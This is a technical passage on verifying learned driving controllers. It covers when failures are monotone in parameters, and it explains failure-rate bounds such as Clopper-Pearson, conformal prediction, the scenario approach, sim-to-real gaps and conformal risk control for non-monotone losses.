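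## Checking whether failures are monotone

A tester who knows that failures are monotone can replace many random tests with a few well-chosen ones. Failures may be monotone in a constant in the requirement, a setting of the component or an operating condition on the road. Logic guarantees this only for some constants in the requirement. For settings and operating conditions, whether failures are monotone depends on how the controller and the physics behave together, and tests can show that they are not.

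### Constants in the requirement

In parametric STL, an engineer leaves some numbers in a formula open, such as τ and c in G[0,τ](gap ≥ c). *Logical Clustering and Learning for Time-Series Data* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2016) calls a formula increasing in a constant if raising the constant never turns a pass into a failure on any run, and decreasing if lowering it never does. The example formula is decreasing in both constants, since a shorter window and a smaller required gap are easier to satisfy.

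Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos (2015), in *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, show how to read the direction off the syntax. Once every "not" stands directly in front of a predicate, the rules are these:

- Raising c loosens f(s) ≤ c and tightens f(s) ≥ c.
- A later end of the time window loosens "eventually" and tightens "always".
- A later start of the window tightens "eventually" and loosens "always".

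If raising a constant loosens the formula everywhere the constant occurs, it loosens the whole formula, because a minimum or maximum cannot fall when none of its arguments falls. The same holds for tightening. For example, raising θ in G[θ,5] a ∧ F[0,θ] b shortens the "always" window and lengthens the "eventually" window, and both changes loosen the formula.

The braking requirement is no longer monotone if one constant sets both of its windows, as in G[0,θ](gap ≥ 2) ∧ F[0,θ](speed ≤ 0.1). A car that stops at 8 s and rolls too close at 12 s satisfies the formula for θ = 10 but not for θ = 5 or θ = 15. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest giving each window its own constant, which makes the formula monotone in each one. The syntax rules can't determine whether every formula is monotone, and Hoxha and colleagues note that the general question is undecidable.

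Requirement mining uses this order to find the values of a constant at which a system fails. A run that fails at one value also fails at every stricter value. In a transmission model, Hoxha and colleagues looked for the longest time θ for which the engine always stays at or below 4,500 rpm. From 3,000 simulations with constant throttle, they estimated that the requirement fails for every θ from about 2.8 s to 30 s. The requirement may hold for 2 s, but a different throttle signal could still violate it, so mining guarantees only which values fail.

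With two open constants, the boundary is a curve or a staircase. For the braking run scored by hand earlier, the strictest pairs (τ, v) that satisfy F[0,τ](speed ≤ v) are (0, 10), (2, 7.5), (4, 4), (6, 1) and (8, 0). Every looser pair also passes. These values describe what the car did, and the engineer still has to decide whether that is good enough.

### Settings and operating conditions

Failures are monotone in the component's braking margin m. The final gap never shrinks as m grows, so increasing the margin never causes a crash. If the car must also stop within 6 metres of the obstacle, failures are no longer monotone in m, because the margin can then be too large.

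*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) uses a mathematical model to order controller settings. A policy trained to imitate demonstrations sends its commands through a standard feedback controller with two gains, stiffness and damping. In the model, a proxy for the accumulated error rises with stiffness and falls with damping, and a sweep over both gains showed the same pattern throughout the sampled region. In simulation, 1% of runs failed with low stiffness and high damping, and 75% failed with high stiffness and low damping. The other two combinations failed in 22% and 26% of runs. The sweep measured the proxy and not failures, so the evidence about failures comes from these four combinations. A later section shows how to choose settings without assuming such an order.

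In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call an autopilot rational if passing a test under critical operating conditions implies passing tests under less critical ones. Conditions are more critical when traffic leaves the car less freedom to move. Li and colleagues observe that most test methods assume rationality.

### What an order saves

Suppose a car passes at severity 0 and fails at severity 1, and failures are monotone, meaning that if the car fails at one severity, it also fails at every higher one. Bisection can then locate the boundary to within 1/128 in seven more runs, whereas an even grid with the same resolution needs 129 runs in total.

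When failures are monotone in several parameters, a pass at the most severe corner of a box means the car passes everywhere in the box. If the car fails there, a tester can bisect along the diagonal from the mildest corner to the most severe one to find the point where passes turn into failures. The car passes everywhere that is milder than this point in all parameters and fails everywhere that is more severe in all parameters. The tester then repeats the search in the remaining boxes.

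The saving shrinks as the number of parameters grows. If the crossing lies halfway along the diagonal, the two settled boxes cover half the area for two parameters, a quarter of the volume for three, and 0.2% for ten.

The corner test is dangerous when failures are wrongly assumed to be monotone. In the previous section's example with varying friction and delay, the braking car passes at the most severe corner but crashes in a quarter of the rectangle. A tester who trusted monotonicity would approve the whole rectangle, including that quarter.

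### Monotonic safety with a learned detector

Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, studied a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle after a neural network detects it in camera images. Detection is partly random, so they wanted a lower bound on the probability of avoiding a collision. They assumed "monotonic safety", meaning starting farther away or driving more slowly never lowers this probability.

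Their probabilistic model checker needs a finite model, so they divided distance and speed into intervals. From one cell the car may move to several others, depending on its exact position and speed within the cell. A cautious analysis has to find the worst combination of all these moves. If monotonic safety holds, a closer and faster cell is always worse, so they deleted moves to safer cells. They proved that this leaves the lowest probability unchanged when the assumption is true.

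The trimmed models ran about ten times faster, and up to a hundred times faster for a second system, which must keep water tanks from emptying or overflowing. In the driving simulator CARLA, 20 of 300 runs that started at 160 m and 20 m/s ended in a crash. The trimmed models gave a higher collision probability than these simulations, so they were conservative in this case.

A small calculation in the paper shows that the assumption is not strictly true. A car drives at 11 m/s and checks for the obstacle once a second. At a distance of d metres, the car detects the obstacle with probability 1 − d/20, and each detection slows it by up to 10 m/s.

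- Starting at 13 m, it must detect the obstacle at 13 m and again at 2 m, which has probability 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315.
- Starting at 14 m, it must detect the obstacle at 14 m and then at 3 m or 2 m, which has probability 0.30 × 0.985 = 0.2955.

The closer start is safer because the first detection is more likely.

To measure how much this matters, Cleaveland and colleagues built a braking model small enough to analyse exactly. Of the 17 pairs of cells that the trimming compared, 15 obeyed the order under every combination of moves. The other two obeyed it under only 50% and 66% of the combinations, probably because they lay near a threshold where the braking command changes. The trimmed model put the lowest probability of safety at 0.990 instead of the true 0.986, and so put the collision probability at 1.0% instead of 1.4%. For a small water-tank model, trimming gave a lowest probability of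 safety of 0.303 instead of 0.261.

The paper describes the trimmed models as conservative in practice. Comparison with simulations supports this for the large braking model, but both exact calculations erred on the unsafe side. An assumption that holds for most pairs of states can therefore speed up an analysis but does not give a guaranteed bound.

### Neural certificates for monotone systems

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use an order to prove safety for systems with thousands of state variables. They need a simulator that returns the next state f(x, u) for any state x and input u, and they make two assumptions:

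- The system is monotone, so if x ≤ y and u ≤ v in every coordinate, then f(x, u) ≤ f(y, v).
- If a state is unsafe, every larger state is unsafe too, as with traffic density above a limit.

The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function B that is low on the starting states and high on the unsafe ones. If B is at most some level δ now, it must also be at most δ at the next step, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. Checking this condition for every state would take infinitely many simulations.

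Monotonicity reduces the check to the corners of finitely many boxes. Ignoring the input, suppose a box has lowest corner a and highest corner b. Every state x in the box satisfies x ≤ b, so f(x) ≤ f(b). If B is monotone as well, B(f(x)) ≤ B(f(b)), so showing that B(f(b)) ≤ δ proves the bound for every state in the box. If B(a) > δ, B is above δ throughout the box and no check is needed. Alavi and colleagues train a neural network that is monotone by construction to serve as B, and stop when it meets all the corner conditions.

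| System | State variables | Simulator samples | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Population model | 2,000 | 2,301 | 62 |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 542 |
| Power-grid oscillators | 13,659 | 13,666 | 787 |

On the three large systems, the two competing methods either found no certificate within 12 hours or ran out of memory. The new method may also need many boxes. A traffic example with only two state variables failed with four boxes and succeeded with 103,000. If training never meets all the conditions, the method gives no verdict, and the system may still be safe.

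This method assumes monotonicity, usually based on the physics. A controller can undermine that assumption. For example, a braking car's physics is monotone if closer and faster count as larger and acceleration is the input. But a sensible controller brakes harder as danger grows, so the car that starts closer may be the slower one a moment later, and the closed loop need not be monotone. Alavi and colleagues avoid this by training a controller that is itself monotone. They also point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one by separating the influences that raise a variable from those that lower it, though a tester with a black-box controller rarely knows which influences are which.

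### How learned components break the order

A controller that reacts strongly to large disturbances can handle them better than moderate ones. Cleaveland and colleagues proved this for a simple controller that brakes at 10 m/s² within 11 m of the obstacle and at 3 m/s² farther away, with a 50% chance of detection each second. Starting at 20 m, a car moving at 9 m/s avoids the collision with probability 0.5, but a car moving at 8 m/s avoids it with probability only 0.34. After one second, the faster car is at 11 m, where strong braking begins, while the slower one is still at 12 m. This controller is hand-written, and although training could plausibly produce the same pattern in a neural network, that remains a conjecture.

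Switching between manoeuvres has more support from closed-loop tests. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots and report that most lacked rationality or a related property, determinacy. An autopilot is determinate if, whenever it passes a manoeuvre from one state, it also passes from every later state along the way. They link rationality to how consistently an autopilot chooses between control policies.

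In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested seven driving agents in CARLA on a corridor between two parked cars, using 12 corridor widths and three traffic seeds. They recorded separately whether an agent attempted the passage and whether it got through without contact. If an agent passes cleanly through wide corridors, hits the cars in narrower ones and stops before the narrowest, it collides only at intermediate widths.

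Four widths counted as blocked. The agent PlanT 2.0 passed the widest of these, 2.07 m, without contact in all three runs. In its other nine runs, it made contact in six and stopped in three. If the stops came at the narrowest width, its collisions were not monotone, because they occurred only at the two middle widths. Two other agents made contact in all 12 blocked runs, so their collisions do not suggest this pattern. The requirement also matters, because the order changes if a needless stop counts as a failure too.

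Uneven training data is an obvious possible cause of a failure band like the braking car's, but the evidence supports only part of that explanation. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) examined a controller that had been refined with feedback from a single operating point. The controller's reported reliability of 90.11% fell to 18.7% under other initial states, weather and threshold settings, and to 16.9% when the vehicle also had to be able to recover. Performance can therefore drop sharply away from the training conditions. A middle band of failures would also require performance to improve again at more severe conditions, which this result does not show.

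A model can be non-monotone even when its training data are monotone. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) gives a loan example in which the training data favour longer employment contracts. A decision tree that fits all the data still grants a high loan for a contract length of 9 and only a medium loan for 10, with income and number of children unchanged.

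Some training methods rule out such reversals, but a monotone component does not guarantee monotone failures. Suppose the braking network's estimate never rises with friction, but stays at 10 m for friction between 0.35 and 0.51 and is accurate elsewhere. With the 2 m margin, the car starts braking at 12 m in that range, which is too late for friction between 0.35 and about 0.425. At 0.34 the estimate is accurate again, so the car passes. The estimate and the stopping distance are both monotone, but the outcome depends on the difference between them, which is not monotone.

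*Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) maps robustness over 20 × 20 grids of system parameters. Robustness often declined smoothly with conventional controllers, but it fluctuated locally with a learned cart-pole controller and dropped abruptly with learned cruise and water-tank controllers. These maps are a reason not to assume that failures are monotone, but they don't prove that failures are non-monotone. An abrupt drop can still be monotone, and a fluctuation changes whether the system meets its specification only if robustness crosses zero. Each grid value is also the lowest robustness that a search found, so some of the fluctuation could come from searches that missed the true minimum.

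### A narrow band that bisection misses

Suppose retraining has narrowed the braking network's faulty band. On a scale where 0 is a friction coefficient of 0.2 (slippery) and 1 is a coefficient of 0.8 (dry), the car now passes at both ends and fails only between 0.42 and 0.45, which corresponds to coefficients between 0.452 and 0.470. At a coefficient of 0.46, it hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s.

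A tester who assumes monotonicity stops after two runs and approves the range, because both ends pass. Extending the range to an icy coefficient of 0.1, where the car fails, doesn't help. The first midpoint, 0.45, is just outside the band, so the car passes there and bisection converges on the ice boundary. The same could happen with the wider band.

Each uniform random test has a 0.03 probability of hitting the band, so n tests all miss it with probability 0.97ⁿ. Ten tests have a 26% chance of at least one hit. Raising that chance to 95% requires 0.97ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means at least 99 tests.

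An even grid of 35 tests, spaced just under 0.03 apart, is certain to hit the band. But the tester has to know that any band is at least 0.03 wide, and a grid with this spacing in three parameters needs 42,875 tests. The 99 random tests are enough for any number of parameters, provided that 3% of the tested conditions fail.

### Looking for order violations

An order violation is a pair of runs in which the car fails at one value and passes at a more severe one. If the outcomes are repeatable, one such pair shows that the failures are not monotone. In the example, a tester who has found the crash at 0.44 needs only one more run to show this, at a more slippery value such as 0.3, where the car passes.

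Finding no violation establishes much less. Eleven tests at 0, 0.1, …, 1 all pass, and a set of runs without a failure can't contain a violation. The check is therefore most useful after a search has found a failing run. A tester can proceed as follows:

1. Compare all existing runs in which one is at least as severe as the other in every parameter. This needs no new simulations.
2. Take each failing run, make one condition more severe and run it again. Then make several conditions more severe together.
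3. Add tests where the training data are sparse, and on both sides of any value at which the controller changes its manoeuvre or braking level.
4. Repeat the two runs of any apparent violation.

With many parameters, existing runs provide few comparisons. Two independent random tests with d parameters are comparable with probability 2^(1−d). A hundred tests form 4,950 pairs. About 1,240 of these are comparable if the tests have three parameters, but only about 10 are if they have ten. The deliberate changes in step 2 avoid this problem.

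Sharma and Wehrheim automated the search for violating pairs in ordinary prediction models. They train a decision tree to imitate the black box and use a logic solver to find a pair that violates the order in the tree. They then try the pair on the real model. If it is not a violation there, they add the results to the training data and repeat. In experiments on 90 models, this could outperform random methods. A tester could apply the same method to the outcomes of closed-loop runs, but a tree trained only on passes would predict no failures, so the solver would find no pair.

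If the simulator is random, a single failure at a mild value and a single pass at a severe one may be due to chance, so the tester has to compare failure probabilities. Bulat and colleagues found that even a fixed traffic seed does not reproduce a run in their setup. If the car fails in 12 of 20 runs at the mild value and 2 of 20 at the severe one, chance is an unlikely explanation. With equal failure rates, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur about 0.1% of the time. If the tester picked this pair from many because it looked suspicious, they should confirm the difference with fresh runs.

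Fitting a curve can also hide a violation of monotonicity. Bulat and colleagues fit a logistic curve to outcomes along each axis and report where it crosses one half. A logistic curve can cross one half only once, so a band of failures between two passing regions would shift or flatten the fit instead of appearing as two boundaries. A tester should therefore plot the raw outcomes before fitting a curve.

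## Bounding the failure rate of one fixed component

If failures aren't monotone, a pass on one road no longer implies a pass on others, but a tester can still bound how often the car fails. This requires keeping the component fixed and drawing each run's operating conditions independently from the same stated distribution. In the braking example, suppose friction is uniform between 0.2 and 0.8. The failure rate p is the probability that a run drawn this way violates the requirement. The probability of seeing a given number of failures in n runs depends only on p and n, so the shape of the failure region doesn't matter. A single band covering 3% of the friction range gives the same probabilities as thirty separate bands of 0.1% each.

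### From clean runs to a bound

All n runs pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises and reaches 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After n clean runs, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because n clean runs would have less than a 5% chance if the true rate were higher. For 300 runs, this bound is 0.99%. The bound is approximately 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million, which is why testers use importance sampling for rare failures, as a later section explains.

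The method's 95% confidence level means that, whatever the true failure rate, at most 5% of test series produce a bound that is too low. The probability that this particular car fails less than 1% of the time is a different quantity, because it also depends on what the tester believed before testing.

When k of the n runs fail, the same reasoning gives the Clopper-Pearson bound. It is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

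Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. For 300 runs it gives:

| Failures in 300 runs | Observed rate (%) | Upper bound at 95% confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 5.59 |

The runs must be independent. If a test team drives 30 times on each of 10 roads, it has sampled only 10 friction values. If the outcome depends only on friction and all 300 runs succeed, they support a bound of 26%, not 1%.

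### A floor for the next score

Counting failures ignores the robustness values. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, uses them to set a lower bound on the next run's robustness. For example, if a tester sorts the robustness values of 199 independent runs, a new run's robustness will be at least the 10th smallest value with probability at least 95%.

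The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. When the new run's score is ranked with the other 199, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places. It falls below the 10th smallest of the other 199 only if it is among the lowest 10 of all 200, which has probability 10/200. Ties can only lower the probability that it falls below.

The tester ranks the scores of K runs from lowest to highest and takes the score at rank (K + 1)·δ, rounded down, as a floor, where δ is the permitted probability that a new run scores below it. The rank must be at least 1, so K must be at least (1 − δ)/δ, as Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. A 95% guarantee therefore needs only 19 runs, with the lowest score as the floor. A new run passes with probability at least 1 − δ if the floor is positive, and even a negative floor limits how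 badly a new run is likely to fail.

That 95% is an average over all the samples of 199 runs the tester might have drawn. Some samples contain too few bad runs, which makes their floor too high. For a continuous score, the share of new runs above the floor follows a beta distribution, here with parameters 190 and 10. Its mean is 95%, but the share is lower than that for about 46% of samples and below 92.2% for 5% of samples.

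A regulator who approves one car from one sample will usually want a guarantee for that sample. The tester can give one by choosing a lower floor, such as the 5th smallest of the 199 scores, which gives at least 95% confidence that at least 95% of new runs will score no lower. This stronger guarantee needs at least 59 runs, up from 19. Lindemann and colleagues give a simpler formula for it, based on Hoeffding's inequality. At these levels that formula gives no finite floor with fewer than about 640 runs, so the exact binomial calculation is worth the small extra effort.

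### How bad the worst runs are

A floor that 90% of runs reach does not limit how far the other 10% can fall below it. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies two risk measures from finance to robustness. Value at risk (VaR) at level 0.9 is the score that separates the worst tenth of runs from the rest. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.9 is the average score within that tenth. The paper reverses the sign of both, so a positive risk is bad.

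The original braking network misjudges frictions from 0.35 to 0.5. With the final gap as the score, the worst tenth of runs have frictions between 0.35 and 0.41. At 0.41, the car needs 3.2 m more road than it has, which is the VaR. The average shortfall across these runs is 4.2 m, which is the CVaR.

With the narrower band from 0.452 to 0.470, only 3% of runs crash. The worst tenth of runs consists of these crashes, which overshoot by 1.8 m on average, and harmless runs that stop 2 m short. Together they stop 0.9 m short on average, so the CVaR is −0.9 and looks safe. A tester should report tail risk alongside the failure rate, using a tail small enough to contain only failures.

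Estimates from a finite sample need a correction here too. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) bounds the VaR at level 0.9 by taking the sample's value at a slightly higher level, which is 0.916 for its 50,000 runs and 95% confidence. The CVaR bound also requires a known limit on how bad a run can be, since one very bad run missing from the sample could otherwise raise the average by any amount.

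### The scenario approach

Engineers who design controllers by optimisation arrive at the same bounds from another direction. They would like to choose numbers that satisfy a constraint under every operating condition, which would mean infinitely many constraints. In the scenario approach, they impose the constraint only for N randomly drawn conditions and solve that smaller problem. If the problem is convex and has d numbers to choose, then with 95% confidence a new condition violates the solution with probability at most ε, where

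Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

This is the Clopper-Pearson equation with d − 1 in place of the number of failures, so each additional number tuned on the test runs raises the bound as much as one more failed run would. With 300 runs, tuning one number gives a bound of 0.99%, and tuning five gives 3.0%. The theorem applies to a frozen network but not to one trained on the same runs, because training a neural network is not a convex problem. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) uses the theorem with d = 1, where the tuned number is the lowest score among the 300 runs. With 95% confidence, a new run scores at least this much with probability 99%.

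Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, applied the approach to a neural controller that keeps three vehicles from colliding. The state has nine dimensions, covering the vehicles' positions and headings, which is too many for the standard grid-based proof. The trained network assigns every starting state a value, and states above a chosen threshold form the supposedly safe set. They drew 3,684,118 states from one such set, simulated the controller from each, and found 731 unsafe runs, or 0.0198%. This result gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe.

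An earlier version of Lin and Bansal's method allowed no failures, so it raised the threshold until the sample contained none. Allowing some failures increased the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81 but lowered the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974%. Both guarantees hold with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, and requiring such high confidence weakens them only slightly when there are millions of simulations. Lin and Bansal also prove that conformal prediction with a separate calibration sample reduces to the scenario approach, so a tester gains nothing by running both.

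### Tests that no longer count

These bounds assume that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. Suppose the tester instead plans to stop after 300 runs if none fail, but to continue to 473 if exactly one fails, since one failure in 473 runs also gives a 1% bound. Although each calculation is correct on its own, a car with a true failure rate of 1% then has a 7.5% chance of approval, more than the 5% allowed at the stated confidence level.

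As explained earlier, runs from a guided search can't be used to bound the failure rate. Neither can a random sample that the designer has already used for repairs. If 20 of 1,000 roads cause crashes and the designer retrains the network on those 20, the network may then pass all 1,000 only because it has learned those 20, so the tester needs to draw new roads at random.

Retraining also voids the certificate, which covers only the weights that the tester ran. New weights can remove one faulty band and create another, even if the average score improves. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) presents a method for selecting safe training data and likewise limits its certificate to that data. The method fixes the scoring rule and the list of candidate thresholds before drawing 200 recorded runs to label, and then certifies the share of unsafe runs in the selected data. For the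 controller trained on that data, the paper reports measured costs without a bound.

Choosing among several components by their test results causes a related problem. If ten candidates each fail in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one passes 300 tests without a failure is about 40%. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot before one reached 99% at 95% confidence, but 20,000 further simulated scenarios for each final controller agreed with the bound. The next section deals with testing many settings at once.

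### When the simulator is wrong

A failure-rate bound computed from simulation applies only to the simulator. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) shows how much even two models of the same robot can differ. It tests a controller for a small wheeled robot. The controller's design allowed for the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator, but assumed the simulator was deterministic. Of 1,000 simulator runs from the same starting position, 44 ended in a collision, which gives a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 5.6% on the failure rate from that position. The paper's new method measures the gap as a function of state and command, and accounts for the randomness. It needs repeated simulator runs for every sampled pair of state and command, and it bounds only the error in the average next state, so a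 single step can deviate further.

Akella and colleagues measured the gap on hardware. They gave a wheeled robot 600 commands, compared each movement with a simple model's prediction, and found a largest error of 0.198. With 95% confidence, a new one-step error stays below this value with probability 99.5%. They then tested the controller in simulation, adding a random disturbance of up to this size at every step. All 40 later hardware runs succeeded, as did 10 on a four-legged robot.

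The hardware runs alone support failure bounds of only 7.2% and 26%. The 99% from the simulation doesn't automatically carry over to the hardware, because the 99.5% applies to a single step and a run can last 200 steps. Independent random disturbances also tend to cancel out, while a modelling error, such as friction always being too high in the simulator, pushes the same way at every step.

Another correction enlarges the required margin, on the same principle as the safe tube described earlier. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that if the real and simulated signals never differ by more than Δ, the real risk is at most the simulated risk plus Δ, in suitable units. If Δ is random, its CVaR can be used instead.

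They tried this on six neural controllers that steer a model car through a corridor using laser distance readings. With ideal readings, all six looked safe. With readings from a generator trained on real sensor data, all six had positive risk, and the controller with the lowest VaR under ideal readings had the highest risk. To test the correction, they used runs in which some laser beams dropped out to predict the risk under the generated readings. The predicted upper limits for the CVaR, between 1.6 and 2.5, were valid but more than ten times the direct estimates, which were between 0.10 and 0.18. The correction also required 5,000 pairs of runs with matching random conditions, which a tester can arrange between two simulators but often not between a simulator and a road.

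Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct the simulator's average instead. Suppose the braking car passes on 97% of 5,000 simulated roads. The tester also drives the real car on 100 of these roads, chosen at random. The real car passes on 94 of them, while the simulated car passed on 98. The correction is −4 percentage points, so the estimate for the real car is 93%. A confidence interval around this estimate is valid however poor the simulator is, but it is narrower than one from the real runs alone only if the simulated and real outcomes usually agree.

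In their experiments with robot arms, this saved 20 to 25% of the hardware trials. If the same saving applied to the braking car, a plan with 300 real runs would still need 225 to 240. They also describe a case in which the gap was too large for simulation to help.

### When the roads change

A bound on the failure rate can fail when operating conditions change, even if the simulator is perfect. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles such changes by assuming a known limit on the distance between the test and deployment distributions. It measures this distance with an f-divergence, such as total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

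Suppose the total variation distance is at most 0.04. To keep a 95% guarantee on the new roads, the tester needs a 99% guarantee on the old ones, so the floor drops from the 10th smallest of the 199 scores to the 2nd smallest. If the distance is 0.05 or more, no number of runs can give a 95% guarantee on the new roads.

The same idea works while a system is running. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies it to the difference between a run's predicted and actual robustness. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that enlarges the set of predicted trajectories to allow for a shift, computes the lowest robustness in that set, and triggers a safety override if that value is negative.

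For small failure rates, a limit on how much more frequent any condition becomes is often more useful than total variation. If friction used to be uniform between 0.2 and 0.8 and is now uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, the total variation distance is 0.67, which is too large for that correction to be useful. But no friction has become more than three times as frequent, so a 1% bound on the failure rate becomes 3%. If the new roads include frictions below 0.2, which the tests never covered, this correction fails too. With either correction, the tester has to measure the new conditions, because the old test results don't include them.

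### A 1% bound and a certain crash

Suppose that after further retraining, the braking network fails only when friction is between 0.460 and 0.466. This band is 1% of the friction range, so the statement "at most 1% of runs fail" is true. However, on a road with a friction of 0.463, the car crashes every time. If wet weather brings the friction of all roads in a district to between 0.45 and 0.48, one run in five ends in a crash.

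More runs would estimate the 1% more accurately, but the average would still not reveal the band. Conformal prediction does not help either, because, as Lindemann and colleagues note, a guarantee for each individual input is impossible without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs. A tester could divide the friction range into 100 intervals and bound the failure rate in each, but 299 clean runs per interval would add up to 29,900 runs for friction alone. Locating the band with fewer runs requires the mapping methods described in a later section.

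## Certifying component settings when the failure rate is not monotone

A designer who can still adjust a controller's braking margin, confidence threshold or feedback gain wants a setting whose failure rate is at most some target α. A failure-rate bound for one frozen controller doesn't help the designer choose that setting. As with choosing among several components, the setting with the fewest failures may have done well partly by chance, so the guarantee has to hold for whichever setting the designer picks after seeing the results.

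In the simple braking car, a larger margin never causes a crash. Now suppose a retrained network keeps re-estimating the distance to the obstacle while the car brakes. If braking began at certain distances, the network sometimes stops detecting the obstacle and releases the brakes. The car must also stop within 6 m of the obstacle, which gets harder with the largest margins. The designer simulates 1,000 randomly drawn roads with each of ten margins. The target failure rate is 2%, and the designer accepts a 5% chance of certifying any setting that exceeds it.

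| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (m) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Failures in 1,000 runs | 5 | 4 | 7 | 31 | 28 | 8 | 6 | 11 | 19 | 40 |

A tester who assumed that the failure rate is monotone between settings 1 and 7 would test only those two, see 5 failures at setting 1 and 6 at setting 7, and approve every setting in between. These include settings 4 and 5, which failed in 3.1% and 2.8% of their runs.

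### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction to the choice of a setting. Each run i has a loss Lᵢ(λ) at each setting λ, for example 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. A larger λ means a more cautious setting, and the loss must never rise as λ grows. With R̂(λ) for the average loss over n runs and B for the largest possible loss, the rule picks the smallest λ for which

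n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

If no setting qualifies, the rule picks the most cautious one, whose loss must be at most α on every run. The expected loss of a new run at the chosen setting is then at most α. For pass/fail losses, the rule counts the new run as a failure in advance. With 1,000 runs and α = 2%, a setting can have up to 19 failures and still qualify.

The proof has three steps:

1. Imagine that the tester could also see the new run and picked the smallest setting λ′ whose average loss over all n + 1 runs is at most α. The actual rule assumes the worst loss for the new run, so its choice λ̂ is never smaller than λ′.
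2. The new run is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 runs. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore their average loss, which is at most α.
3. Because the loss never rises with the setting, the new run's loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at λ′.

The third step fails in an example with four roads. Setting 1 crashes on roads A and B, setting 2 crashes on roads C and D, and setting 3 never crashes. The tester shuffles the roads, drives three of them and keeps the fourth as the new road. With a target of 50%, the rule allows one crash in three runs.

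- If the new road is A, the other three contain one crash at setting 1. The rule picks setting 1, and the car crashes on A. The same happens with B.
- If the new road is C, the other three contain two crashes at setting 1 but only one at setting 2. The rule picks setting 2, and the car crashes on C. The same happens with D.

The car crashes every time on the new road, which is twice the failure rate the target allows. If all four roads were visible, λ′ would be setting 1. On road C, the car passes at setting 1 but crashes at setting 2, which violates the assumption in the third step that raising the setting never turns a pass into a crash.

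Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without monotonicity the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum B. Their repair counts a run as failing at a setting if it fails there or at any larger setting. This makes the loss monotone and restores the guarantee, but it works well only if the original loss was nearly monotone. In the braking example, no setting qualifies because the 40 failures of setting 10 count against every setting. If the three largest margins are dropped, settings 1 to 3 still don't qualify because the 31 failures of setting 4 count against them. A milder repair makes only the average loss monotone, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove its guarantee only in the limit of infinitely many runs.

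### What the 2026 extensions assume instead

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) requires stability instead of monotonicity, meaning that adding or removing one run hardly changes the risk of the chosen setting. The measure of stability is the difference between two averages over n + 1 runs. The first averages each run's loss at the setting that the actual rule chooses from the other n runs. The second averages the losses at the single setting that a reference rule chooses from all n + 1 runs. If the first average exceeds the second by at most β in expectation, and the reference rule has risk at most α − β, then the actual rule has risk at most α. Monotone losses give β = 0. In the four-road example the two averages are 100% and 50%, so β is 50 percentage points and the theorem gives no useful bound.

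The theorem holds for settings with any number of dimensions, but it requires a β for each rule. Angelopoulos derives a small β for losses that change continuously with the setting, provided that the average loss crosses α steeply and isn't close to α at any smaller setting outside that crossing. If the average loss came close to α at two distant settings, a single run could switch the choice from one to the other. A pass/fail loss jumps from 1 to 0, so it doesn't meet the continuity condition.

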